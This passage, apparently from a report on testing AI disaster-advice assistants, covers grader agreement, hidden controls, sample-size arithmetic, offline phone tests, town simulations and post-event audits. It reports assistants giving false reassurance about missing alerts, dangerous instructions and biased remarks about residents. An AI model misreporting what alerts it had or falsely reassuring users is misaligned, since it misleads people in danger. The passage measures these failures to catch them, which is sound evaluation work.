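Here chance alone would give 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The three doctors who set the correct answers for Ramaswamy and colleagues reached 0.90 on a version of kappa for several raters. Questions about people will probably produce more disagreement than medical ones. If residents remain split after discussing a case, testers should accept either answer or report the split, since an average would hide the split.

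Language models can do some of the grading if people check them. The automatic grader in Wu and colleagues' study agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.78). Simple keyword searches are much riskier. One that Fadurudeen tried found only 4 of 57 cases of false reassurance. Salvi and colleagues hid 45 control answers, six of them with a deliberately dangerous instruction, among the real ones, and all four of their AI judges scored every control in the correct range. A disaster test should include hidden controls for both mistakes, because a grader that catches "leave the generator in the garage" may still miss "people like that are usually looters".

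### How many cases

A small test can miss frequent failures. In Fadurudeen's 16-case pilot, the model that had to disclose its missing alerts never gave false reassurance, but that result was consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. In the full study, the model failed almost half the time.

If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, this chance must be no more than 5% when *q* is 1%:

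*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

so the test needs 299 cases without a failure, or about 300. A test that allows one failure needs 473. Testers have to choose between these plans at the start, because if they keep adding cases until the result looks good, the 95% no longer holds.

The cases must also be independent. Eighteen versions of one scenario, such as a knock at the door, are useful for finding bias but don't count as 18 independent cases. Repeated runs of the same question don't count as separate cases either. Fadurudeen's 69 alert cases came from 59 separate events. A test of 300 cases about floods and generators wouldn't show that advice to police is safe, so each important kind of advice needs its own 300 cases.

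Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because if 40,000 people ask the same question, 400 of them get a bad answer. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without a failure, which is realistic only if automatic graders grade most of the answers and people check a sample.

### Testing without a connection

Assistants that run on a phone need to be tested on one. Salvi and colleagues put a small version of Google's Gemma model on a Pixel 7 Pro, switched on airplane mode and unplugged the charger. The first words of an answer appeared after about 7 seconds and the whole answer after 15. The main problem was the quality of the answers. Across 41 first-aid questions, the best version averaged 2.51 out of 5, and no judge gave any of its answers full marks. A medical professional who rated some of the answers without knowing which version had produced them gave similar scores.

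The marking scheme suits a blackout. An answer that only says to call emergency services can't score above 2, because the user may have no signal. Training on first-aid examples raised the average score from 1.26 to 2.34, but having the model check its own answers for danger in a second pass made almost no difference. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on a small model to catch its own mistakes.

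Assistants that need the internet require a different test, in which testers cut the connection before the question, halfway through the answer and just after a search for alerts. Testers should then rate only what reached the screen, such as the first 30 words of a reply that broke off. They should also check that the assistant doesn't present an hour-old alert as current when the connection returns.

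### Simulating a whole town

Advice can pass all of these tests and still empty the shops, as in the example of the town with 12,000 packs of water. Testers should run the most common answers through a model of a town; for water, a spreadsheet is enough. They should raise the share of households that follow the advice from 1% to 60% and note the share at which the water runs out or the roads jam.

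Evacuation advice is harder to test because people watch each other and change their minds. In Mendoza and colleagues' simulation, language models play residents who differ in age, work, tolerance of risk and trust in alerts. The residents live on a grid where fire and traffic spread, and they choose a goal, then a route, then their next few steps. In one check with just two residents and a fire, the cautious resident kept as far from the fire as possible, and the risk-taker passed closer to it. This shows that the models follow their character descriptions, but it is little evidence that real people would move that way.

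A simulation's assumptions can also reintroduce the myth that people behave irrationally in disasters. Mendoza and colleagues call people's behaviour "irrational", although they also mention people helping neighbours and relatives. Simulated residents who act irrationally could make heavy policing look necessary, while the overly polite characters that language models tend to produce could make it look pointless. Testers should run each piece of advice with different levels of theft, helping and trust in officials, and prefer advice that works across all of them. If advice fails in the simulation, testers have good reason to review it, but a pass doesn't show that the advice is safe.

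### Auditing the advice after a real event

After each major event, an independent team should check what the assistant told people. The team needs the answers, the alerts that were active at the time, and a record of which sources the assistant could reach. It should review a random sample of conversations as well as any that led to complaints, because complaints alone would overstate the failure rate. It should also try to reach people who asked but never got an answer, or the audit will cover only users whose phones kept working.

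People often discover burglary and fraud late, so the team should check outcomes again after a few weeks and after about six months, comparing the assistant's estimates with police records. If the assistant told 1,000 households in different places that their chance of a burglary was 2%, about 20 should have had one. A count of zero would suggest that the estimate was too high, and a count of 80 that it was too low, though unreported burglaries would lower the count.

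The team should publish the failures along with the overall rates, after removing names and addresses. Each failure can become a new private test case. The developer should repeat the whole test whenever it changes the model, its instructions or its source of alerts, since any of these can change the advice. The team should also audit events in which no trouble was reported, because police records would show nothing unusual if an assistant had frightened people across a county into ignoring their neighbours for two nights.
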